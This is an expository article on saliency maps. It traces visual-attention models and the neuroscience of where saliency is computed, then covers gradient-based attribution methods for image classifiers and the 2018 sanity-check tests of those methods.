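# The saliency map in visual neuroscience and in explainable AI

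## The saliency map as a model of visual attention

A saliency map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, with larger numbers at locations that matter more by some measure. Vision science and machine learning use different measures. In vision science, a *visual saliency map* records how much each location in a scene differs from its surroundings. According to the theory behind it, such a map guides bottom-up attention, which the stimulus draws regardless of the viewer's task or goal, so the map can be used to make predictions about a viewer. In machine learning, a *gradient saliency map* records how fast a classifier's score for one class changes when each pixel of one image changes slightly.

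A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score, or logit, for each class, such as "dog" or "telephone". A further step turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the rate for that pixel is 3. Arranging these rates in the shape of the image gives the gradient saliency map. The visual saliency map uses neither a classifier nor a gradient, and it is nearly thirty years older.

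### Selecting one location at a time

By the early 1980s, visual search experiments had led psychologists to divide seeing into two stages. Viewers first register simple features such as colour and orientation, quickly and across the whole visual field, and then recognise objects more slowly, at one attended location at a time. Anne Treisman's influential feature integration theory explains why some targets are easier to find than others. A single red bar among green bars "pops out", meaning that viewers find it about equally fast whether there are five green bars or fifty. But a red horizontal bar among red vertical bars and green horizontal ones takes longer to find the more bars there are, because neither its colour nor its orientation is unique and viewers have to combine the two features location by location.

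Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman wanted a network of simple neuron-like units that would select locations in this way. In *Selecting One Among the Many* (1984), they argued that selection is needed because running every procedure for counting or inspecting things at all locations in parallel leads to a "combinatorial explosion" in the resources needed. That memo, from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, already contains the term "saliency map". Later authors usually cite Koch and Ullman's journal article, *Shifts in selective visual attention* (1985).

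A system that selects locations before it recognises anything can't define "interesting" in terms of objects, so Koch and Ullman defined it as difference from the surroundings. A set of feature maps covers the visual field, one for each elementary property: colour, edge orientation, direction of movement and depth. Inhibition between neighbours makes locations that differ from their surroundings stand out, so a red blob gives a weak signal among other red blobs and a strong signal among green ones. All the feature maps feed into a single saliency map, which represents how conspicuous each location is overall.

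A winner-take-all network then finds the most active unit in the saliency map and silences the rest. Koch and Ullman showed that if every unit inhibits every other, the network oscillates for many inputs and never settles. They proposed a knock-out tournament instead. Units compete in small groups, the winner of each group advances to the next level, and a second set of units traces the final winner's path back to its location. With a million inputs and groups of ten, this takes at most 12 steps and about 2.2 million units. Neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, so 12 steps seemed compatible with the 30 to 50 milliseconds people need to shift attention.

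The network copies only the properties of the winning location into a central representation. This is how it can identify the red horizontal bar. Central units can register "red somewhere" and "horizontal somewhere", but they can register that a single object is both only when selection restricts their input to one place. The winner's activity then decays and the next most conspicuous location takes over, with a bias towards places that are nearby or similar. Koch and Ullman wanted to show that simple mechanisms, compatible with the known anatomy of the cortex, could shift attention without relying on higher concepts. They did not insist that the brain contains this particular network.

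### The algorithm

The design did not include a method for computing a saliency map from a photograph. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) supplied one in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. Their program has fixed parameters and was not trained on human gaze.

The program first makes copies of the image at nine scales, from full size down to 1/256 of the width and height, blurring and halving at each step. It then compares fine copies with coarse ones by subtraction. A pixel in a fine copy covers a small patch of the image (the centre), and the corresponding pixel in a coarse copy averages a much wider patch (the surround). The difference is large only where the centre differs from its surround. The centre comes from scale 2, 3 or 4, and the surround is three or four scales coarser, which makes six pairs.

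The program takes these six differences for seven quantities: brightness, red against green, blue against yellow, and the strength of edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. That makes 42 feature maps, of which 6 are for intensity, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation. (Anyone re-implementing this should watch the signs. Taken literally, the printed colour formula gives zero for a pure red spot on an equally strong green ground, whereas the text around it describes a unit that such a spot excites.)

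An object that stands out in one of the 42 maps may be lost in the clutter of the other 41 when the maps are added up. To prevent this, a normalisation operator rescales each map to a fixed range, so that its highest peak has a set value M. It then finds the average m of all the map's other local peaks and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)².

Suppose one red bar appears among green bars, all vertical and equally bright, and M is 10. In a red-green map, the red bar produces the peak of 10, and the green bars produce small peaks that average, say, 2. The factor is (10 − 2)² = 64, which raises the red bar's peak to 640. In an intensity map, every bar differs from the background by about the same amount. The highest peak is 10, the others average 9, the factor is (10 − 9)² = 1, and the peak stays at 10. When the maps are summed, the red bar has by far the highest peak, so it pops out. Adding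 more green bars would hardly change this, because the factor depends on the average height of the other peaks and not on how many there are. Oddly, if a map contains only two equal peaks, the factor is zero and both vanish.

After normalising the maps, the program adds up those of each kind at scale 4, a grid of 40 by 30 for a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. For orientation, it first adds up the maps for each angle separately, then combines the totals. This produces three "conspicuity maps", for intensity, colour and orientation, which the program normalises again and averages. The three channels are separate because of the hypothesis that, in vision, similar features compete strongly with one another while colour, intensity and orientation contribute independently.

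The average drives a layer of simulated neurons, which charge faster at more salient locations and feed a winner-take-all network. The first unit in that network to reach threshold draws the focus of attention to its location. The focus is a disk with a radius of one-sixth of the image's shorter side. The program then suppresses that disk for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time. This suppression, known as "inhibition of return", is an effect that psychologists have measured in people. It makes the focus move to the next most salient location every 30 to 70 milliseconds. In one photograph, the focus goes first to an orange telephone box.

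Itti and colleagues ran the program on standard search displays, and it showed two patterns that people also show. When the target differed from the distractors in orientation, colour, intensity or size, the focus landed on it first, however many distractors there were. When only a conjunction of features set the target apart, the search time rose linearly with the number of distractors. A red horizontal bar in a mixed array produces one of many peaks for red and one of many for horizontal, so no map gets a large factor and the focus has to move from bar to bar until it reaches the target.

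The programmers chose features that physiologists had already characterised well in the visual cortex, so it is not very surprising that a lone red or tilted bar pops out. The linear rise for conjunctions is better evidence for the model, because nobody had to add a rule for it. However, features the programmers did not choose cannot pop out. Itti and colleagues gave T-junctions, line endings, closed contours and motion as examples of what their version would miss.

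### Predicting where people look

The 1998 evidence was weaker for photographs. Most of the locations that the program selected were faces, flags, people, buildings or vehicles, but Itti and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective reference for comparison. Across 258 images, they found that the first location selected contained 2.5 times the average amount of fine detail. Human fixations also favour detailed patches, but they noted that this does not establish that people and the program select the same ones.

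Saliency maps can now be tested against recordings of eye movements. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark withholds the fixations for three sets of images and scores submitted predictions against them. One common score, the AUC, is roughly the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place where people looked than to a place where they did not, so guessing earns 0.5. The benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300* lists the 1998 model at 0.543, barely better than guessing, with a correlation of 0.13 between its maps and the maps of human fixations. These scores are for one implementation, tested in 2019, and other versions of the algorithm may score differently.

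Deep networks trained on recorded fixations do far better. DeepGaze, for example, takes features from a network built for image recognition and fits them to human gaze data. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) introduced a network that set new best results on all three of the benchmark's datasets. In *AVAtt* (2026), a test on paintings, deep models also clearly beat the 1998 model and other classic ones. The best network, UNISAL, reached a correlation of 0.695 with the fixations of a held-out half of the viewers, still below the 0.807 reached by the other half's fixations.

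The 1998 program computes only contrast, whereas a gaze-trained network can learn anything that correlates with fixations, including recognisable objects and viewers' habit of looking at the middle of a picture. These rankings therefore do not test two theories of saliency against each other. Some of what the network learns does not carry over to other pictures. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* reports a performance drop of around 40% when a model trained on one dataset is tested on another, and training on more varied data did not close the gap. Refitting fewer than 20 parameters, such as those for centre bias and the spread of fixations, recovered more than three-quarters of the lost performance. High scores show that gaze is predictable from the image, but not that a map of local contrast guides it.

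In their 2001 review, *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, Laurent Itti and Koch treated contrast as only one influence on attention. They distinguished a fast, involuntary form of attention, which takes 25 to 50 milliseconds per item, from a deliberate form that depends on the task and takes 200 milliseconds or more. They also wrote that object recognition and scene understanding strongly constrain where attention goes. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) takes this idea further with a model that, like people, has sharp vision only near the point of fixation. The model moves that point to understand the scene as well as possible, and human-like fixations emerge even though saliency is not its goal. If that result holds up, some of the fixations that a saliency map predicts may have another cause, because informative things often stand out as well.

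Contrast does seem to influence eye movements. In *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing*, White, Berg and colleagues (2017) found a small but statistically solid effect in monkeys watching nature videos. They counted eye movements towards the patch of the scene that a given neuron responded to. The monkeys made 2,387 when a saliency program rated the patch high and 2,080 when it rated the patch low, and the movements started about 15 milliseconds sooner for the high-rated patches.

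### Where the brain computes saliency

The main purpose of that monkey study was to find the map in the brain. There are three main candidates. Itti and colleagues cited evidence for the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in directing attention. Others favour the primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual signals enter the cortex after a relay in the thalamus. The third candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from both the retina and V1 and helps steer the eyes. It evolved long before the cortex.

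The dispute has lasted because all three regions contain neurons that fire more for conspicuous things. A region with such neurons may compute saliency, merely receive the result, or hold a "priority map", which mixes saliency with the animal's goals. *How is visual salience computed in the brain* (Veale, Hafed and Yoshida, 2017) sets a stricter standard for a saliency map, which should be laid out like the visual field and respond to conspicuity regardless of which feature causes it.

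The V1 saliency hypothesis, which Zhaoping (2014) sets out in *The V1 hypothesis*, does not need a separate master map. V1 neurons that prefer the same feature suppress one another when they respond to neighbouring places. Neurons that respond to a bar unlike its neighbours escape this suppression and fire more, and their higher firing rate is the saliency signal. The hypothesis is supported by the finding that a uniquely tilted bar becomes more salient when one eye sees it and the other sees the background. This effect points to an early stage of the cortex, where neurons still carry information about which eye a signal came from.

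White and colleagues recorded single neurons in the colliculus of three monkeys and compared their firing with the output of a program derived from the 1998 model. In the superficial layers, firing rose with computed saliency in 27 of 34 neurons, whether the next eye movement went towards the location or away from it. In the intermediate layers, the relation disappeared when the monkey was about to look the opposite way, which fits a priority map. The parietal and frontal cortex do not project to the superficial layers, so they are unlikely to be the direct source of the signal there. V1 does project to the superficial layers, but White and colleagues did not record from it.

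A follow-up study, *Superior colliculus encodes visual saliency before the primary visual cortex* (White, Kan and colleagues, 2017), reports that V1 neurons respond earlier to the appearance of a stimulus, but the saliency signal emerges earlier in the colliculus. White, Kan and colleagues interpret this to mean that collicular neurons pool the output of many V1 neurons into a map that no longer depends on any one feature.

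Yan, Zhaoping and Li (2018), in *Bottom-up saliency and top-down learning in the primary visual cortex of monkeys*, found the opposite timing. They implanted electrodes in V1 in two monkeys and showed them one bar tilted differently from the uniform bars around it. From its onset, the response was stronger when the difference in tilt was larger, even before the animals had learned to search for the bar. The conflict may come from how responses were averaged. Each V1 neuron has a preferred orientation, and among neurons that preferred the background's tilt, a more conspicuous bar produced less firing before training. The saliency signal could be separated only by pooling neurons whose preferences balanced out.

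Timing can show which region has the signal first, but not which region is necessary. Lesions are better evidence of that. Veale and colleagues describe monkeys that had lost V1 and still moved their eyes much as the saliency model predicts. Colour, brightness and movement still guided their gaze, but orientation no longer did.

The most detailed human evidence comes from *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues scanned 20 people with 7-tesla functional MRI, which can distinguish layers within the cortex. The participants counted faint flickers of a central cross while a patch of four bars, tilted by 90, 15 or 0 degrees against its background, appeared off to one side. Theories of where the brain computes saliency predict different patterns across the layers. If V1 computes it, the signal in V1 should be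 strongest in the superficial layers, where sideways connections are densest, and the signal in the parietal cortex should be strongest in the middle layers, where input from earlier areas arrives. Liu and colleagues found this pattern. People who were more sensitive to the difference in tilt also showed a stronger signal in superficial V1 (a correlation of 0.54), with no such relation in the parietal cortex.

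The result is strong evidence against a parietal origin, at least for this kind of stimulus. The evidence against the colliculus is indirect, because the scans did not cover it and the argument depends on how a collicular signal should look when it reaches the cortex. The only feature tested was orientation, which was also the one feature that stopped guiding gaze in monkeys without V1. Yan and colleagues also used orientation alone. V1 could well be the source of saliency for tilted bars but unnecessary for a red spot or a sudden movement. Liu and colleagues expect their finding to extend to other features, based on earlier behavioural studies. Zhaoping is a co-author of both of these V1 studies, and Itti is a co-author of both colliculus studies.

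The mouse colliculus can do the basic computation alone. In *Recurrent circuits encode de novo visual center-surround computations*, Cui, Song and colleagues (2025) cut slices of mouse midbrain, which removed all input from the cortex, and used light to activate the nerve endings arriving from the retina. Activating the surround of a neuron's patch before its centre reduced the excitation from the centre by 62% on average, by quieting neighbouring neurons that would otherwise have amplified the signal.

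The circuit that Cui and colleagues studied in a dish performs the centre-surround step of a saliency map, but they did not test whether it combines colour, tilt and movement into one map, or whether a seeing mouse relies on it. Mice may also be a poor guide to primates. *Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus*, a mouse study, raises the possibility that V1 came to compute saliency more explicitly during primate evolution. Liu and colleagues cite work on awake primates in which silencing the thalamic relay to V1 abolished the colliculus's responses to visual stimuli, which would mean that without V1 the primate colliculus has no visual signals from which to compute saliency. That is hard to reconcile with the monkeys whose gaze still followed colour and movement after they lost V1, unless the brain reroutes its signals after a lasting lesion.

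## The saliency map as the gradient of a classifier's score

### Where the name came from

By 1990, "saliency" had a technical meaning in neural-network research that was unrelated to visual attention. A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets the weights so that the network makes few errors on a set of examples. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed shrinking networks by deleting the weights with the lowest saliency. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error caused by deleting it. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they estimated the change as hu²/2, where u is the weight and h measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. In a network that read handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the lowest estimated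 saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied the idea to inputs in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They defined an input's saliency as the increase in training error when that input is removed, and cited *Optimal Brain Damage* for the term. They called these values, arranged in the shape of the input, a "saliency map".

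Their inputs were brain scans made by positron emission tomography (PET), which measures neural activity indirectly. They had 64 scans, eight from each of eight people moving their eyes at different rates, and trained a network to predict the rate from the scan. The strict definition would have required them to remove each of 34,863 small cubes of brain from the input in turn, retrain the network and compare the errors, so they used an approximation that skips the retraining. The largest cluster of salient cubes lay in the visual cortex, in line with other analyses of the same data. (The visual cortex is also, by coincidence, a candidate site for the visual saliency map.) For a second network, which distinguished a finger-movement task from rest, the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex.

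The training error is a sum over all the examples, so this method gives one map per trained network and cannot explain the prediction for a single scan. It does not appear to draw on the study of attention, since none of the paper's 14 references is a model of visual attention. Lars Kai Hansen and Benny Lautrup, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Sara Solla on *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks* (1997), where "saliency" again means the increase in error from removing a weight.

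Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the gradient saliency map for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They cited 13 works, none of them on visual attention, and did not cite Mørch and colleagues or *Optimal Brain Damage*. They credited a similar technique to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), who had called their gradients "explanation vectors" in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*.

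Simonyan and colleagues probably got the name "saliency map" from computer vision, where "saliency" had roots in the study of human sight. All three worked at Oxford, where Kadir and Brady (2001), in *Saliency, Scale and Image Description*, had described visual saliency as the quality that makes parts of a scene "pop out" before a viewer attends to them. Kadir and Brady cited Treisman's experiments and a 1995 computer-vision paper with "Saliency maps and attention selection" in its title.

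*An Affine Invariant Salient Region Detector* (2004), which Andrew Zisserman co-wrote, describes a detector that finds regions whose pixel values are hard to predict. It judges a region partly by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the region's pixels that have brightness i. Entropy is low for a cheek, where most pixels are alike, and high for an eye. The detector also requires the mix of values to change as the region grows. It uses no classifier or class labels.

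One of the 2013 paper's three authors had published on saliency in the older sense nine years earlier. The workshop programme of ImageNet (2013), an image recognition contest, lists a talk by Zisserman on 7 December with "Class Saliency Maps" in the title. The word "class" may have been meant to distinguish the new map from the established kind, but this evidence is circumstantial. The paper gives no reason for the name, and "salient" is also an ordinary English word for whatever matters most.

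### From a score to a map

Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of the probability that a model assigns to a class. Their best evidence that such gradients can be informative comes from a model they trained to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They averaged the gradients over 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract their effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

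The gradients also varied between compounds in a way that matched chemists' knowledge, a check that is rarely available for photographs. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the gradient of the predicted probability of mutagenicity with respect to the epoxide feature was positive for almost all non-steroids and just below zero for almost all steroids.

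Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their derivation starts from a much simpler classifier, whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of a weight says how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network has no such fixed list, because the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels. But just as a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, the score is nearly linear for images very close to a given image I₀:

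S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the gradient. The gradient serves as the weights only for this image and images very similar to it.

Back-propagation, which researchers already use to train networks, computes all the rates in w in a single backward pass. It starts at the score and works back layer by layer, multiplying the rates of change along the way. Estimating w by slightly changing each number in the image in turn and rerunning the network would take 120,000 runs for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

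Each pixel now has three rates, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three. If the rates for red, green and blue are 0.2, −3 and 1, the pixel's value in the map is 3. Without the signs, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues used the class score where Baehrens and colleagues had used the probability. They explained this choice in a part of the same paper about generating artificial images that a network would score highly for a class. A class becomes more probable when the scores of other classes fall, so a method based on probability may respond to features of those classes. The same reasoning applies to the saliency maps.

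By definition, the brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change would affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to show where the object is. This expectation does not follow from the mathematics, but they had a way to test it.

The 2013 ImageNet challenge asked entrants to draw a box around the main object in each photograph and name it, with five guesses allowed. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then divided the image by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. All five guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, unlike theirs, was trained on the locations of objects and had an error of 29.9%. The same Oxford group's entry a year earlier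 had also used location labels and had an error of 50.0%.

This is good evidence that the sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object, since the network was trained without any information about where objects were. Some of the error came from misclassifying the object rather than from the maps. On a separate set of images, the network's top five predictions left out the correct class 17.7% of the time. However, the result also depended heavily on the colour segmentation, because the map only had to supply a sample of the object.

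A localisation test also assumes that a good map highlights the object. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction. They found that a classifier's score for "cabbage butterfly" depended partly on the leaf in the picture. A map that accurately showed the leaf's contribution would score lower on a localisation test.

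### The same photograph under both maps

This table sets the two maps side by side.

| | Visual saliency map | Gradient saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as input | An image | An image, a classifier and a class |
| What a high value means | The location differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness or edge direction | A small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot |
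| What happens if the class changes | Nothing | The map changes |
| What it predicts | Where viewers tend to look when no task guides them | How the class score responds to small changes in the image |
| What would refute it | Viewers look elsewhere, or look there for another reason | Nudging the pixels changes the score by different amounts |

The last entry for the gradient map is a weak test. The map is by definition a list of rates, so the rates are correct if the program has no bugs. Correct rates do not establish the more interesting claim, that the map explains why the classifier chose its answer.

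The two maps can differ on a picture of a green chameleon among green leaves. The 1998 program would give the chameleon a low value because it has nearly the same colour and brightness as the leaves, and its edges run in many directions, as theirs do. A classifier may still recognise the chameleon from the shape of its head or the curl of its tail. Small changes there could then alter the "chameleon" score a great deal, so the gradient map would be bright in places where the visual map is dark.

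Conversely, an object can be bright in the visual map and dark in the gradient map, as the orange telephone box that the 1998 program picked out first could be. Suppose the photograph also contains a dog, and we compute the gradient map of the "dog" score. If the classifier has learned to ignore telephone boxes when it scores dogs, the gradient at the box will be close to zero, however orange the box is. The box may become bright in the gradient map for "telephone box", while the visual map stays the same because the photograph has not changed. But a classifier trained on photographs in which dogs often sit beside telephone boxes might use the box as evidence for a dog, and then a bright box in the "dog" map would be correct.

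Such clear disagreements are probably uncommon in everyday photographs, because people tend to photograph things that stand out and label the photographs with the names of those things. A map that only highlighted conspicuous objects could therefore be mistaken for an explanation of a classifier.

### From sensitivity to contribution

Researchers soon used "saliency" for more than gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used "saliency methods" for a broad class of tools that highlight relevant parts of an input. Many of these are attribution methods, which score each input feature by its share of the model's output or its influence on that output.

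The first of the new methods changes the question from sensitivity to contribution. Suppose a linear score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 100. The gradient is larger for x₁, at 3 against 0.1. Yet x₁ contributes nothing to the score of 10, and x₂ contributes all of it. **Gradient times input** multiplies the two:

xᵢ × ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

For this linear score it gives 0 and 10, which is the right division. It can still fail for a network, because its score may level off.

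The simplest case has a single input. Let f(x) = min(1, x), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. A small network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore assign x no importance, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0.

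This problem is called saturation. In a classifier, it may arise when the evidence for a class is so strong that a little more or less makes no difference. Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed that their explanation vector vanishes where the model's probability for a class peaks. They suggested looking at second derivatives, but acknowledged that this does not help where the function is completely flat.

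Sundararajan and colleagues proposed **Integrated Gradients**, which compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The formula averages the gradient for feature i along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value. For f(x) = min(1, x) with baseline 0 and input x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the change in x is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

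The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a linear model, the gradient is constant along the path, so each attribution is the weight times the difference between input and baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In their discussion of linear models, Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly include an extra factor of one half, which would make the attributions add up to only half the change in the output.

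Integrated Gradients' attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, completely black pixels get zero attribution because they are the same as the baseline, even if the classifier recognises a black dog by its dark fur. Gradient times input also gives these pixels zero attribution, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment to test it. When a map looks wrong, either the method or the model may be at fault, and tests that alter the image can introduce errors. Their axioms include completeness and a rule that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal attributions to interchangeable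 features with equal values.

This is weaker than proving that Integrated Gradients is the correct explanation. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every step along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

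**SmoothGrad** addresses a different complaint, which is that gradient maps often look like scattered specks. It adds random noise to the image N times and averages the resulting maps:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gₙ)

Here E is the map from any chosen method, and each gₙ is a fresh sample of noise. Averaging gradients in this way hardly helps with saturation if the noise is small. For min(1, x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes x below 1 only about 2% of the time, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

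**Guided Backpropagation** alters the backward pass. Ordinary back-propagation lets a rate through a ReLU only if the ReLU received a positive number on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation also requires the rate itself to be positive:

Rᵢₙ = Rₒᵤₜ if z > 0 and Rₒᵤₜ > 0, and otherwise 0

Here z is the ReLU's input, and Rₒᵤₜ is the rate arriving from the layer above. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, and it depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. For example, min(1, x) has slope 1 at x = 0.5. If a network computes this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the rate arriving at the ReLU is −1, so Guided Backpropagation blocks it and returns 0. Guided Backpropagation returns 1 for a network that uses ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is the same function for x ≥ 0.

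**Grad-CAM** works on a layer inside the network. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, each detector produces a coarse grid of responses. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each detector's grid and uses the average as that detector's weight:

αₖ = average over i, j of ∂S_c/∂hₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ hₖ(i, j))

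Here hₖ(i, j) is the response of detector k at position (i, j). A region becomes bright if it strongly activates detectors that raise the class score. The map is blurry because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. **Guided Grad-CAM** sharpens the map by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

In *Salience Maps* (2024), the computer scientist David Bau writes that Grad-CAM lacks a simple theoretical justification like that of Integrated Gradients, and that its averaging step is based on the observation that it works well in practice. Bau also describes **occlusion**, a slower method that uses no gradients. It slides a small grey square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. In one example, the score for "Pomeranian" fell most when the square covered the dog's face. Occlusion needs hundreds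 of runs per image, and the choice of a grey square is arbitrary, but unlike a gradient at a single point, it measures the effect of hiding a whole patch.

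## Whether the map depends on what the model learned

Training changes a network's weights but not the layout of its layers or the photograph that a user later asks about. Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2018 that an explanation of a trained classifier therefore has to depend on the learned weights. They found that some popular methods give nearly the same map after random numbers replace those weights. Those methods cannot help with tasks that depend on what the classifier learned, such as debugging it. For example, their maps cannot show a developer why a classifier mistakes buses for lorries, because they would look nearly the same if the classifier had never been trained on buses.

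The conclusion covers only such tasks. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that a map that doesn't depend on the weights might still carry information about the network's architecture, and they offered their tests as "sanity checks" to run before relying on a method. Their critics mostly accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but disagree about how to measure whether a map has changed and whether a correct map would always change when the weights do.

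### Two ways to undo training

In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues compared a method's maps before and after they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. They mainly tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomised it in 17 stages, from the layer that outputs the class scores down to the layer that takes in the pixels, and computed new maps for the same photograph after each stage. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest intact, to see which layers each method depends on. They repeated the procedure on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

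The label randomisation test compares maps from a model trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures, then trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising individual pictures, and these networks did no better than guessing on new ones. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrained the model and got the same map, the map could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

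Adebayo and colleagues used four scores to compare maps. The first two are rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the pixel values and one without. A rank correlation orders the pixels of each map from lowest to highest value and compares the two orders, giving 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth score, HOG, compares the directions of the edges in each part of the maps. All four scores were near zero when they compared real maps with pure noise, so a high score was a sign of real similarity.

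### Which methods passed

The plain gradient passed both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM did too. Grad-CAM's result is less clear, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high during randomisation, close to those of the methods that failed. The judgement presumably rested on the other scores and on how the maps looked. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that they end up resembling a noisy edge detector rather than plain noise.

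Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their maps hardly changed at any stage of the weight randomisation. For example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and computed the Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray. They computed it again with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

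The label test gave weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation. Its maps changed visibly when the labels were wrong, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person looking at one might well accept it. The paper's abstract describes some methods as independent of both the model and the data, which is too strong given this result.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photographed bird, the outline was still visible after many stages of randomisation, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3, the signed correlation curves for both methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed the test.

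Later papers often get these results wrong. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2018 conclusion as “gradient-based methods are inadequate for explaining models”. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) lists plain backpropagation, which is the gradient map, among the methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) correctly reports that two of the tested methods fully passed.

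### How an untrained network can produce a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Edges also tend to fall on the object that the classifier identifies, so someone who knows the picture shows a bird will easily take the bird's outline as the reason for the answer "bird".

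Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance between saliency maps and edge maps to convolution, using a network with a single 3-by-3 filter. The network applies the filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. In a one-dimensional version, a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and the filter computes −2 times one pixel plus 1 times the next. Within either flat stretch the result is negative (−1 or −5), so the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the pixels have no effect. At the step from 1 to 5, the result is −2 + 5 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The gradient for the row is therefore 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0, which marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

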